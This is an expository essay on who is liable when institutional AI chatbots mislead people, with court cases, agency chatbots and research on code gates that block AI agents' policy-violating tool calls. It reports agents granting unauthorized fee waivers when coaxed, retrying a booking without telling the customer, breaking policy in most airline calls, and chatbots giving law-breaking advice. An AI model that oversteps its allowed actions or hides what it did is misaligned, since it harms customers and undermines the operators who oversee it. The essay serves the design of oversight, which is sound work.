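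Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that when any company puts a generative system between itself and the public, the system's words now count as the company's own. This is a reasonable inference for help desks, because an energy supplier whose AI discusses the supplier's own fees can hardly claim to be passing on someone else's words. But the German ruling against Google concerned a publisher that was the subject of the false statements and had not relied on them. The court ordered Google to stop, which requires no proof of fault under German law. The ruling supports treating the AI's words as the company's own, but it does not settle whether a company must pay a customer it has misled.

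In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds businesses responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee. A breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and possibly an order to compensate customers. For AI that processes refunds, CMA guidance recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the exchanges and check that decisions reflect the right time limits and amounts.

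The comparison with an employee fits an AI with tools better than the Canadian comparison with a web page. A web page only informs, but an employee can also act for the company, within limits that customers can roughly guess. For example, a billing clerk can probably remove a $40 fee but cannot sell a power station.

### Whether a user should take the words seriously

On June 29, 2025, a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chat app about applying to a university. The app described a campus that does not exist and repeated the claim when he objected. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong. When he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He then sued there for 9,999 yuan.

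The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), and the case became widely known in January. A Chinese newspaper account, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), lists four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot declare an intention or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
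- The company had not used the model as a tool to form or convey such an intention.
- Neither common understanding nor business custom gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the AI generated.

The first reason would apply to any AI in China, but the other three depend on the facts, which are different for the energy supplier. It put its AI on the billing desk and presumably gave it a tool for removing fees. A customer who asks that AI about a fee has much better reason to take the answer as the supplier's than Liang had to believe that a chat app would pay him for its mistakes. It is uncertain whether a Chinese court would agree. The original judgment was not public when CTILS published its account in February 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the court gave each reason.

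Liang also argued that the company's carelessness had harmed him. The court found no fault, because the company had displayed accuracy warnings and used standard techniques such as retrieval to reduce errors. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the court found the false information had not affected his later decisions. His case therefore failed on the third premise as well.

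The Hangzhou court refused to impose liability without fault, partly because providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what their models generate. The German courts thought it was enough that a company controlled the system. An operator largely controls which model, documents, tools and filters it uses, but has much less control over any single sentence the system generates. A court will therefore usually side with the user if it requires only control over the system, but with the operator if it requires control over the sentence.

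### Reliance that earned nothing

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an official, Ian Celantano, discussed payment by telephone with Pintarich, who asked him to put the arrangement in writing so he could take it to his bank. Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter, and he did not read it before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The bank lent Pintarich the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The office later demanded the rest of the interest, which by May 2015 came to $344,604.90.

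In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such situations would rarely arise.

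Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and then signed a faulty typescript without checking it, the office could not have disowned the letter. Kerr doubted that cases like this one would stay rare, because government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He pointed out that the bank, which had relied on the letter when it lent money, might suffer too.

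Kerr's view is more convincing for automated correspondence. Under the majority's test, a letter binds the agency if an official reads and approves it, but may not if no official looks at it. To avoid being bound, the agency would have to prove that nobody had reached the letter's conclusion, which is easy when software wrote the whole reply. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, but the majority conceded that its test might not suit every kind of case, and a legislature can override the test. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a count of 29 Australian provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that expressly let computers make decisions.

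During the appeal, the judges raised the possibility of arguing contract or estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on. Pintarich tried to add both arguments, but the court refused because the tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at trial. The court never decided whether his reliance entitled him to anything. Estoppel is also hard to use against a government.

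### Why the three claims ended differently

| | *Moffatt* | Hangzhou | *Pintarich* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | Chatbot on an airline's website | General-purpose chat app | Tax office template that an official filled in |
| Statement | You can claim a refund within 90 days | You will get 100,000 yuan if this is wrong | $839,115.43 will settle your debt |
| Main legal question | Did the airline carelessly mislead a customer? | Did the company make a promise, or cause harm through fault? | Did an official decide to cancel the interest? |
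| Reliance | Bought flights | None proven | Borrowed money and paid |
| Result | $650.88 in damages | Nothing | Interest still due |

All three institutions had chosen their systems, so the first premise cannot explain why the results differed. Liang lacked good grounds to believe the promise and could not prove a loss. Pintarich had good grounds and had borrowed a large sum, but he asked the court to recognize a decision, and his reliance could not create one. Moffatt had good grounds and a loss, and the tribunal treated the claim as one for compensation.

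These cases come from three legal systems and do not form a single doctrine, but they suggest that a user is more likely to recover a loss than to make the institution do what its AI said. If the supplier's customer paid a second late fee because of the AI's reply, her claim resembles Moffatt's. If she has lost nothing and wants only the waiver the AI announced, she needs a rule that gives the AI's words legal effect.

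### Contracts that software makes

Contract law is the most likely source of such a rule, and it accepted automated dealings long before today's chatbots. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual or another electronic agent, even if nobody on the operator's side was aware of its actions. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts that involve electronic agents, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party the contract would bind.

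The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), fills in more of the detail in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which it adopted in July 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Its main rules for a chatbot are these:

- A contract does not fail merely because no person reviewed what the system did (Article 5).
- If the parties have not agreed on another procedure, an action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this (Article 7).
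- A party cannot escape the consequences of breaking the law merely because it used an automated system (Article 10).

The words "for that purpose" might have led to the same result in Hangzhou, because the company did not run its chat app to make compensation agreements. But the energy supplier uses its AI to handle fees, and the model law covers changes to existing contracts as well as new ones, so a waiver from that AI would probably count as the supplier's own act.

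Even if everyone agrees that the AI's promise was the supplier's own, it may not bind the supplier as a contract. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and the customer gave nothing for the waiver. She would have a much stronger claim if the AI had offered to remove the fee in exchange for her signing up for automatic payments, and she had done so.

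### Can a disclaimer break the chain?

A company might object that it warned users not to rely on its AI. This challenges the second premise, since a user who knows that an answer is unreliable has less reason to treat it as the company's word. This defense succeeded in Hangzhou, where the company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the screen. But CTILS reports that the court also required providers to give a conspicuous warning at the appropriate moment when a professional query involves personal or property safety.

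The Munich court was less receptive to Google's argument, reported by DW, that users could check the sources through the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. It replied that a statement does not become harmless because further research could disprove it. The court compared overviews to newspaper front pages, whose publishers answer for a self-contained headline even if the article inside corrects it, and added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link. But the overview carried no notice that its content might be unreliable, so the ruling does not settle what effect a clear warning would have.

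Air Canada's link to the correct rule did not help it, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should double-check one part of a website against another. A specific warning might fare better under that reasoning. If the supplier's AI tells the customer, "Billing makes the final decision on waivers, and your fee stands until it confirms", she knows what to wait for and would be unwise to treat the fee as waived. A footer warning that AI can make mistakes gives her no such guidance, especially if the supplier also invites customers to settle their bills through the chat. The specific warning protects the supplier only if the AI does not then tell her that the waiver is complete.

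### Offers that users coax out

The argument for holding institutions liable for their AI's words doesn't cover most users who talk a chatbot into an absurd offer and then demand that the company honor it. Someone who tricks the supplier's AI into promising a $10,000 credit knows that the supplier never meant to offer it, so the second premise fails. Usually the user has also lost nothing by relying on the promise.

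Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law turns this reply into a test. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a user cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions both hold:

1. The operator could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The user knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it.

The $10,000 credit meets both of the article's conditions, so the trickster gets nothing. The $40 waiver fails the first because the supplier's own website offers it, so the article doesn't protect the supplier against an ordinary customer who claims the waiver.

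Sincere users can also receive absurd offers. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese security guard whose AI offered to sign up his poetry for 100,000 yuan and proposed a signing date. The deal never happened. He seems to have believed the offer, but the second condition also covers what a user *should* have known, and a court might well decide that he should have been suspicious. If he had given up paid work to prepare for the signing, the case for compensating him for that loss would be stronger than the case for enforcing the deal.

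Modest requests are probably the most difficult. Suppose a customer who has already had one fee waiver this year politely asks the supplier's AI for another, and it agrees. Human clerks sometimes make exceptions, so she has no obvious reason to think this one is unauthorized. The supplier would also struggle to call the waiver unexpected, since most agents in Devanathan and colleagues' simulated airline gave in to the same kind of request. As such results become widely known, operators that let an AI waive fees will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen unauthorized waivers.

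## Why public agencies can disown their own guidance

Jake Moffatt got compensation from Air Canada for its chatbot's mistake, but someone misled by a US federal agency often gets nothing. Federal law lets people sue the government for many wrongs by its employees but excludes claims for misrepresentation, the kind Moffatt won. A person who was misled can instead argue estoppel, to hold the agency to what it told them. Joseph Pintarich raised estoppel too late in his Australian tax case, but in the United States even a timely claim usually fails if it asks for public money.

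### Wheat the government would not insure

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945, farmers in Bonneville County, Idaho, applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the government-owned Federal Crop Insurance Corporation. They told the county committee, the corporation's local agent, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which were already sown with winter wheat. The committee replied that the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted the application, which did not mention the reseeding.

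Drought destroyed most of the crop in July. The corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded spring wheat reseeded on winter wheat land. It had published the regulations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, about seven weeks before the farmers applied. Neither the farmers nor, apparently, the committee had known of the exclusion.

A jury awarded the farmers the amount of their loss, and Idaho's highest court agreed, because a private insurer would have had to honor what its agent said. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Frankfurter assumed the same about private insurers and accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed they were covered. But he held that people who deal with the government take the risk that its agent has no authority for what he tells them, even if the agent doesn't know this himself. Congress had let the corporation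 set the terms of insurance and had provided that printing a regulation in the Federal Register gives everyone legal notice of it, so the law treated the farmers as knowing a rule they had never seen.

Justice Jackson dissented. He thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register closely enough to protect themselves, since a farmer who did "would never get time to plant any crops."

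Suppose a federal agency ran the invented energy supplier and had published its late-fee rule as a regulation. If the AI told a customer she had 60 days to ask for a waiver when the regulation allowed 30, *Merrill* would count heavily against her. The payment-plan customer would be in a stronger position because she meets the published conditions and could rely on the regulation itself rather than the AI's reply. The agency would struggle to argue that she had notice of the exclusion, since it appears only in an unpublished staff memo.

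### A pension and an outdated form

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) gave the rule a constitutional basis. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, drew a disability pension and drove a school bus part time. Until 1982, he would lose the pension only if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay two years in a row. Congress then cut the period to one year.

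In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the two-year rule still applied, although it had been repealed, and gave him a form that repeated the mistake. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which had approved his pension, wrote the form in 1981, when it was correct. Richmond earned $19,936 that year and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

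A federal appeals court ordered OPM to pay, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Kennedy's argument for the majority has three steps:

1. Under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, money may leave the Treasury only as a statute authorizes.
2. Congress had set aside the pension fund for benefits that the statute provided, and the statute denied Richmond these benefits.
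3. A court that ordered OPM to pay him would therefore be spending money that Congress had not granted.

Kennedy concluded that "courts cannot estop the Constitution." An OPM official who paid Richmond out of fairness would also have risked prosecution, because knowingly spending more than Congress has appropriated is a federal crime. Choice Home Warranty, by contrast, could pay to settle its chatbot's mistake.

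*Richmond* covers claims for federal money that a statute does not allow. The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other kinds of case, and the Appropriations Clause does not govern state or city budgets. The rule is routine for the claims it does cover. For example, OPM has cited *Richmond* in deciding a claim about an employee's stored annual leave.

### Is the rule fair?

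Kennedy worried mainly about who controls public money. If officials disliked a cut in benefits, they could tell people the cut did not apply to them, and estoppel would give that advice the force of law. The worry applies at least as well to an AI front end. Without this rule, a contractor who wrote a careless system prompt could in effect change a benefit that Congress had fixed.

Equal treatment is another reason for the rule. If a second pensioner had also earned $19,936 in 1986 but had asked nobody for advice, estoppel would restore Richmond's pension and not hers, although Congress had denied the benefit to both. Richmond, unlike her, took the overtime because government staff told him it was safe. That is a good reason to compensate him, but it doesn't show that he met the statute's conditions.

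Kennedy also predicted that agencies would give less advice if they had to stand behind it, and that people who cannot afford lawyers would suffer most. He thought it unrealistic to expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of government employees. That argument is weaker for a chatbot, which an agency can test and correct in one place. But a chatbot can repeat one mistake to far more people than a clerk can, so an agency that had to pay for every error might well shut it down.

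Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that Richmond had gone to his former government employer and asked the right questions. He argued that courts could reserve estoppel for serious injustices, and that the possibility of such claims had not noticeably drained public funds in almost 30 years. He also gave examples of the Court reading fair exceptions into strict statutes. In one, the State Department had told a foreign national named Moser that he could claim exemption from military service and still become a citizen later. The statute barred this, but the Court let him become a citizen because he had not knowingly given up the right.

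Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose, but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring." He wrote that Congress had already appropriated money for disability pensions and that the dispute was only about the rules for paying it out.

The majority said that Congress can provide relief in hard cases, and Congress has sometimes done so. In 1981 the Court rejected a claim for Social Security benefits from someone who had not filed a written application in time. In 1989 Congress provided that people who fail to apply for such benefits because of official misinformation can count as having applied on the date they received the misinformation. That change took eight years and helped only people with one kind of problem.

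The argument about control of public money is strong when a citizen wants a benefit that the legislature has refused, but much weaker when an agency wants to punish someone for following its advice, because excusing a fine doesn't require the agency to pay anything.

### Legitimate expectation in Britain

Under the English doctrine of legitimate expectation, a court can hold a public body to a clear and unqualified promise when breaking that promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. In the best-known case, a health authority promised Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients a home for life at a particular facility, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held in 1999 that the authority could not go back on its promise.

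Under this doctrine, judges still weigh the promise against the public interest, and they generally will not make an authority do something that a statute forbids. Someone in Richmond's position would therefore probably lose in England too. The doctrine helps most when the authority has discretion, as it would over a fee waiver.

### Simple explanations of complicated law

Agencies have to explain complicated law to people who mostly won't read much of it. *Automated Agencies*, a 2023 law review article by Blank and Osofsky, calls one common result "simplexity", in which the government explains the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to make it simpler. For example, a one-line summary that omits a tax rule's exceptions misleads everyone to whom an exception applies, though it would be accurate if Congress repealed the exceptions.

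Emma, the chatbot of the US immigration agency USCIS, matches typed questions to information on the agency's website. When Blank and Osofsky asked whether permanent residents could leave the country for eight months, Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. That was true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. Users had to follow a link that did not look important and read the page it opened to learn this.

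The Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant asks fixed questions and then gives an "answer". Blank and Osofsky tested it with the case of a car salesman who wants to deduct the cost of a business degree. After a few yes-or-no questions, the tool called the cost deductible. But the IRS has fought such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. In another test, the tool classified a student's swimming scholarship as taxable, although an IRS ruling might have exempted it.

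Errors in either direction hurt the taxpayer. If the salesman is audited, the tool's answer does not bind the IRS, and the tool is not on the exclusive list of sources that support a "reasonable basis" defense against some penalties. Blank and Osofsky's *Automating Federal Agencies* points out that such a taxpayer may owe both the tax and a penalty for doing what the tool advised. The swimmer's family would pay too much and, because the IRS has no reason to challenge them, would probably never learn of the mistake.

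These costs fall mainly on people who cannot pay for advice. A wealthy taxpayer's lawyer reads the statute and the court decisions, and may write a formal opinion that protects the client from some penalties.

### What officials thought about reliance

For *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), Blank and Osofsky examined the automated guidance of every federal agency from 2019 through 2023. In the fall of 2021 they also held ten interviews with officials from USCIS, the IRS and the federal student aid office, which had the most developed tools, and from the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies build them. They did not interview users, so the interviews are evidence of what officials believed, not of how the public behaved.

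Some officials said that users did not rely on the tools at all, because the tools gave only general information and reliance began when someone took a further step, such as filing a form. All the officials agreed that users legally could not rely on the tools. Yet USCIS reported in 2020 that Emma had answered more than 35 million inquiries, and the tax assistant had over five million visits that year. It seems unlikely that so many people would consult a government tool about their taxes or immigration status and then ignore what they read.

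Officials were also very confident in the answers. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate" because staff had approved all of it, so at worst the tool might pick the wrong topic. But approval shows only that the agency accepts the text, not that the text suits the person who asked. None of the agencies kept a public archive of old answers, so someone who followed an answer that the agency later rewrote might have no record of it. Richmond at least had OPM's outdated form to show the court.

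In their book *Automated Agencies* (2025), Blank and Osofsky argue that agencies make the problem worse by making guidance seem more personal than it is, overlooking that users may rely on it, and failing to disclose that users have no legal right to rely on it. Agency lawyers did not always help write or check the guidance, and the people in charge tended to have technical backgrounds and to think the answers were not "law".

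In the 2023 article, Blank and Osofsky propose two kinds of protection:

- **Binding answers.** If a tool gives everyone the same statement, the agency should have to stand by it, provided that it does not conflict with formal law.
- **Protection from penalties.** People who reasonably follow a tool should be able to cite its answer as a defense against penalties, even if the answer depended on details that they typed in.

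They would not make tailored answers binding, because users could enter false details to get the result they wanted. Richmond would still have lost under their condition about formal law, because the old form contradicted the statute. Protection from penalties would probably help more people, and it leaves the law unchanged.

### What ACUS asks of agencies

Part of this research was for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work. In June 2022 it adopted Recommendation 2022-3, which appears in ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). The main requests on accuracy, notice and reliance are these:

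| Subject | What agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Publish procedures for reviewing content, test the tool periodically, and promptly update it when the law changes or an error appears |
| Notice | Tell users that the tool is not human, warn them when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and link to the law where practicable |
| Notice of changes | Show when the agency last updated the tool, and keep a searchable public archive that explains the updates |
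| Reliance | Give users a written record with the date and time, and consider whether good-faith reliance should excuse a penalty |
| Departing from an answer | Announce prominently, including in the written record, if the agency claims the right to do so |

ACUS does not ask agencies to honor the advice people get from their tools. An agency could follow every recommendation in the table and still fine someone for taking its advice, as long as it had considered the matter and given a warning. The written record may be the most useful item, because without one a citizen can hardly prove what advice they received. According to Blank and Osofsky, the tax assistant offered no downloadable record until ACUS made this recommendation.

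ACUS also asks agencies to publish their tools' programmed questions and answers. This works for Emma and the tax assistant because the programs that Blank and Osofsky describe choose among prewritten texts, as Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*. A language model writes a new answer each time, so an agency that uses one has no complete list of answers to approve or publish. For tools that learn to answer differently over time, ACUS asks agencies only to explain how they developed and maintain the learning process.

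### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot of this newer kind in October 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services. The city promised business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

In March 2024 reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, found that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It told them they could take a share of their workers' tips, and that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances. When the reporters repeated a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, they got two answers very different from the one he had received.

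The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* reports that the city responded by changing the chatbot's page to call it a beta product and tell visitors not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice". But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, contradicting the city's warning.

Adams said the city would fix the problems. It did improve some answers, but it also seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, decided in early 2026 to end the project. He called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4.

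Before the errors came to light, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada case on a public panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, because government cannot afford to lose people's trust even once. The remark is also partly true of the law, since governments are often better protected than airlines against claims by people they have misled.

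Suppose the city had fined a shop owner for a "cards only" sign that the owner put up after the city's own chatbot said stores could refuse cash. The Markup's articles do not report such a case. The disclaimer would have strengthened the city's position against the owner, but it would not have made the sign legal. The disclaimer also defeated the chatbot's purpose, which was to let owners check the rules without looking them up elsewhere.

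Holding the city to everything its chatbot wrote would not have been the right solution either. If a restaurant owner kept part of the staff's tips because the chatbot had approved it, the workers should not lose their legal right to that money over a conversation they took no part in. It would be fairer to cancel the owner's fine but still make the owner repay the tips. The city could promise this relief in advance without giving up any of its rules, and it would then have a financial reason to find the chatbot's errors before reporters did.

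## Writing the institution's rules as code that blocks forbidden actions

An institution can prevent many of an AI's mistaken approvals by placing a gate between the AI and its tools. The gate is a program that checks each state-changing call against the institution's rules and runs the call only if they permit it.

Many operators put the policy in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *COMPASS*, which tested seven models on 5,920 queries about what organizations allow and prohibit, found that the models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of the prohibited requests designed to be hard to catch. Code that checks dates and account records gives the same answer however persuasive the customer is.

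### Policy-as-code and Rules as Code

Policy-as-code means writing an institution's rules so that a program can apply them. Software companies already do this to control access. An administrator uses a policy language such as Cedar to specify who may open which files, and a separate program checks each request.

Rules as Code is a related public-sector approach to policy-as-code. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, a working paper for the OECD, describe it as a government publishing an official version of its rules that computers can use, alongside the text that people read. According to *Policy as Code, Rules as Code*, a Canadian government page on GCwiki, Rules as Code helps computers reason about rules, while policy-as-code helps them use rules to govern. A calculator that works out someone's benefit is an example of Rules as Code, and a gate that stops an improper payment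 is an example of policy-as-code.

According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a system called TAXMAN was already reasoning over tax law in 1977. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the current practice of writing rules as code to New Zealand's Better Rules programme of 2018. In the same year Denmark began to insist that new laws be "digital-ready". In France, the public finance authority has turned parts of the country's tax law into code, using a language called Catala. Catala places each line of code beside the legal text it implements, so that a lawyer can compare them.

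Governments hope that a shared version of the rules, written as code, will keep different systems consistent. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* points out that every organization running a digital system for US benefits interprets the rules for itself, and does so again whenever they change. The invented energy supplier has the same problem on a small scale, since it has three versions of its late-fee rule.

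### The late-fee rule as a gate

As readable pseudocode, the gate for the supplier's published late-fee rule could look like this:

```
before waive_late_fee(account, fee):

    bill_date   = from billing system: date of the bill with this fee
    last_waiver = from billing system: date of last waiver, or "none"
    asked_on    = from chat record: date the customer asked

    if any of these facts is missing
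        BLOCK  "cannot check the rule"
    if asked_on is more than 30 days after bill_date
        BLOCK  "asked too late"
    if last_waiver is less than 12 months before asked_on
        BLOCK  "already waived once in 12 months"
    otherwise
        ALLOW
```

Two customers ask for a waiver on March 20. One is the payment-plan customer, and the other had a fee waived last October.

| Check | Payment-plan customer | Customer with an earlier waiver |
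|---|---|---|
| Are all the facts available? | Yes | Yes |
| Days since the bill | 17 | 15 |
| Last waiver | None | October 12 |
| Result | Allow | Block: already waived once in 12 months |

Writing the rule this way forces the supplier to settle questions that its website leaves open. "Once in 12 months" could mean any 12-month period or a calendar year. The 30 days could run from the date on the bill or the day it arrived. The pseudocode counts to the day the customer asked, so she doesn't lose the waiver if the AI takes until day 31 to make the call.

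When the gate blocks a call, it should return the reason so that the AI can explain the refusal or try something else. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which encodes policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, measured how much this helps. Agents on τ²-bench completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 70.9% with a guard that returned reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. With a guard that returned no reasons, they completed 68.9%, a significant drop. Both guards blocked every call that the policy denied.

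### Where the gate gets its facts

If the supplier's programmers had let the model fill in a field called "eligible", the gate would allow every waiver the model had already decided to grant. The gate must get its facts from a source the model cannot write to.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written policies into gates that accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the model writes that the customer has approved a change, the gate ignores it.

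*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) lets a user's message establish a choice or consent, but requires a tool result to establish eligibility. The supplier's customer can therefore establish that she wants a waiver by saying so, but if she says she has never had one before, a tool result has to confirm it.

Yu and colleagues also let each confirmation authorize only one attempt. In one test, a customer approved a booking, the booking tool rejected the data format, and the agent tried again without telling the customer. The gate blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then apologized and transferred the customer to a person. This limit stops an agent from using an old approval for a different action, but here it prevented a booking the customer had plainly agreed to.

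The gate also depends on the institution's records. If the billing system filed last October's waiver under the wrong account, the gate will allow another.

### How NOMOS turns a document into rules

The supplier could write its one rule by hand, but an airline's policy runs to dozens of clauses. NOMOS translates such a document in four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the document into clauses and notes where each one came from.
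2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. No other pass uses a model.
3. **Resolve.** A program checks whether each proposed rule could work, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

Each rule has five parts:

r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The predicate is a condition, such as "this reservation is basic economy". The tools are the calls that the rule guards. The clause is the policy sentence that the rule was translated from, so a person can check the translation. A rule is either a *forbidden* rule, which blocks a call while its condition holds, or a *precondition*, which blocks a call until its condition holds.

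The type of rule matters when a fact is missing. Suppose the supplier forbids a waiver if the account has had a recent one. If the code expresses this as a prohibition and the lookup fails, the prohibition isn't triggered and the waiver goes through. A precondition would block the waiver, because nothing has shown that the account has no recent one. The late-fee pseudocode prevents the same error by checking for missing facts first.

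People first write a fixed set of conditions, 34 for the three customer-service domains in τ²-bench, and the code that evaluates each one. The model can only propose rules that block a call when one of these conditions is true. When Yu and colleagues let the model write rules more freely, some were backwards and blocked what the policy allowed. The model's proposals also vary each time, so NOMOS runs the extraction five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of runs.

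For the late fee, someone at the supplier would have to write conditions for "asked more than 30 days after the bill" and "had a waiver in the past 12 months". If nobody writes a condition about payment plans, no extracted rule can include one.

### Rules that could never work

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by finding their user ID from an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no customer could have gotten past the first step. The Resolve pass exempted those two tools from the rule.

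Yu and colleagues counted such defects among the 79 rules the model proposed for the airline and the 53 it proposed for the shop.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Authentication blocked until authentication | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for a lookup | Customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
| The rule needs a detail that the tool doesn't take | Insurance condition on the flight-change tool | 8 | 1 |
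| No tool can ever satisfy the rule | Authentication required where no tool provides it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and cannot be narrowed | Compensation condition on all tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped proposals that lost the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A stronger model did not solve the problem. A leading commercial model wrote an authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool, and attached it to all 14 tools, which would have blocked every call.

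The Resolve pass takes milliseconds because it needs only the rule, the list of tools and two small tables about the vocabulary. But it checks each rule separately, so two rules can both pass the check and still block each other.

### Replaying rules over past transcripts

The model can write a rule that passes every structural check but contradicts the policy. One such rule came from the telecom policy, which tells agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The rule blocked payment requests *while a bill was overdue*, which is the only time an agent should send one.

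Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying the rules over old transcripts of agents that had worked without a gate. They counted how often each rule would have blocked a call in conversations where the agent had completed its task. The payment rule would have blocked 47 of 49 requests, above their warning level of 90%. The same condition guarded the tool for restoring a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. They therefore judge each pairing of a rule and a tool separately, so that a fault in one pairing doesn't lead them to discard a sound one.

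No rule for the airline or the shop reached the warning level, though one would have blocked 5 of 6 bookings, mostly because agents had made several changes after a single "yes". A high blocking rate is a reason to read the transcripts. It doesn't prove that the rule is bad, since an agent can complete a task and still break the policy.

### What the gate changed

To test the finished gate, Yu and colleagues ran a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, repeating each task four or five times. They checked the transcripts against separate handwritten rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, because grading the gate by its own rules would have been circular.

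| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The size of the drop depends partly on how one reads the policy. The hand-written rules require a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" may cover several changes the agent announced together, violations still fall substantially, from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop.

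The airline agent also made far fewer changes, because the gate blocked 226 attempts. A gate that blocked everything would have no violations either, so completion rates matter as much as violation rates. The airline agent completed more tasks with the gate, probably because τ²-bench mainly scores the final state of the database, where a forbidden change counts as a failure. The gain on single attempts could be due to chance, but the agent's rate of succeeding at the same task two, three or four times in a row rose significantly. The small drop in retail completions was not significant.

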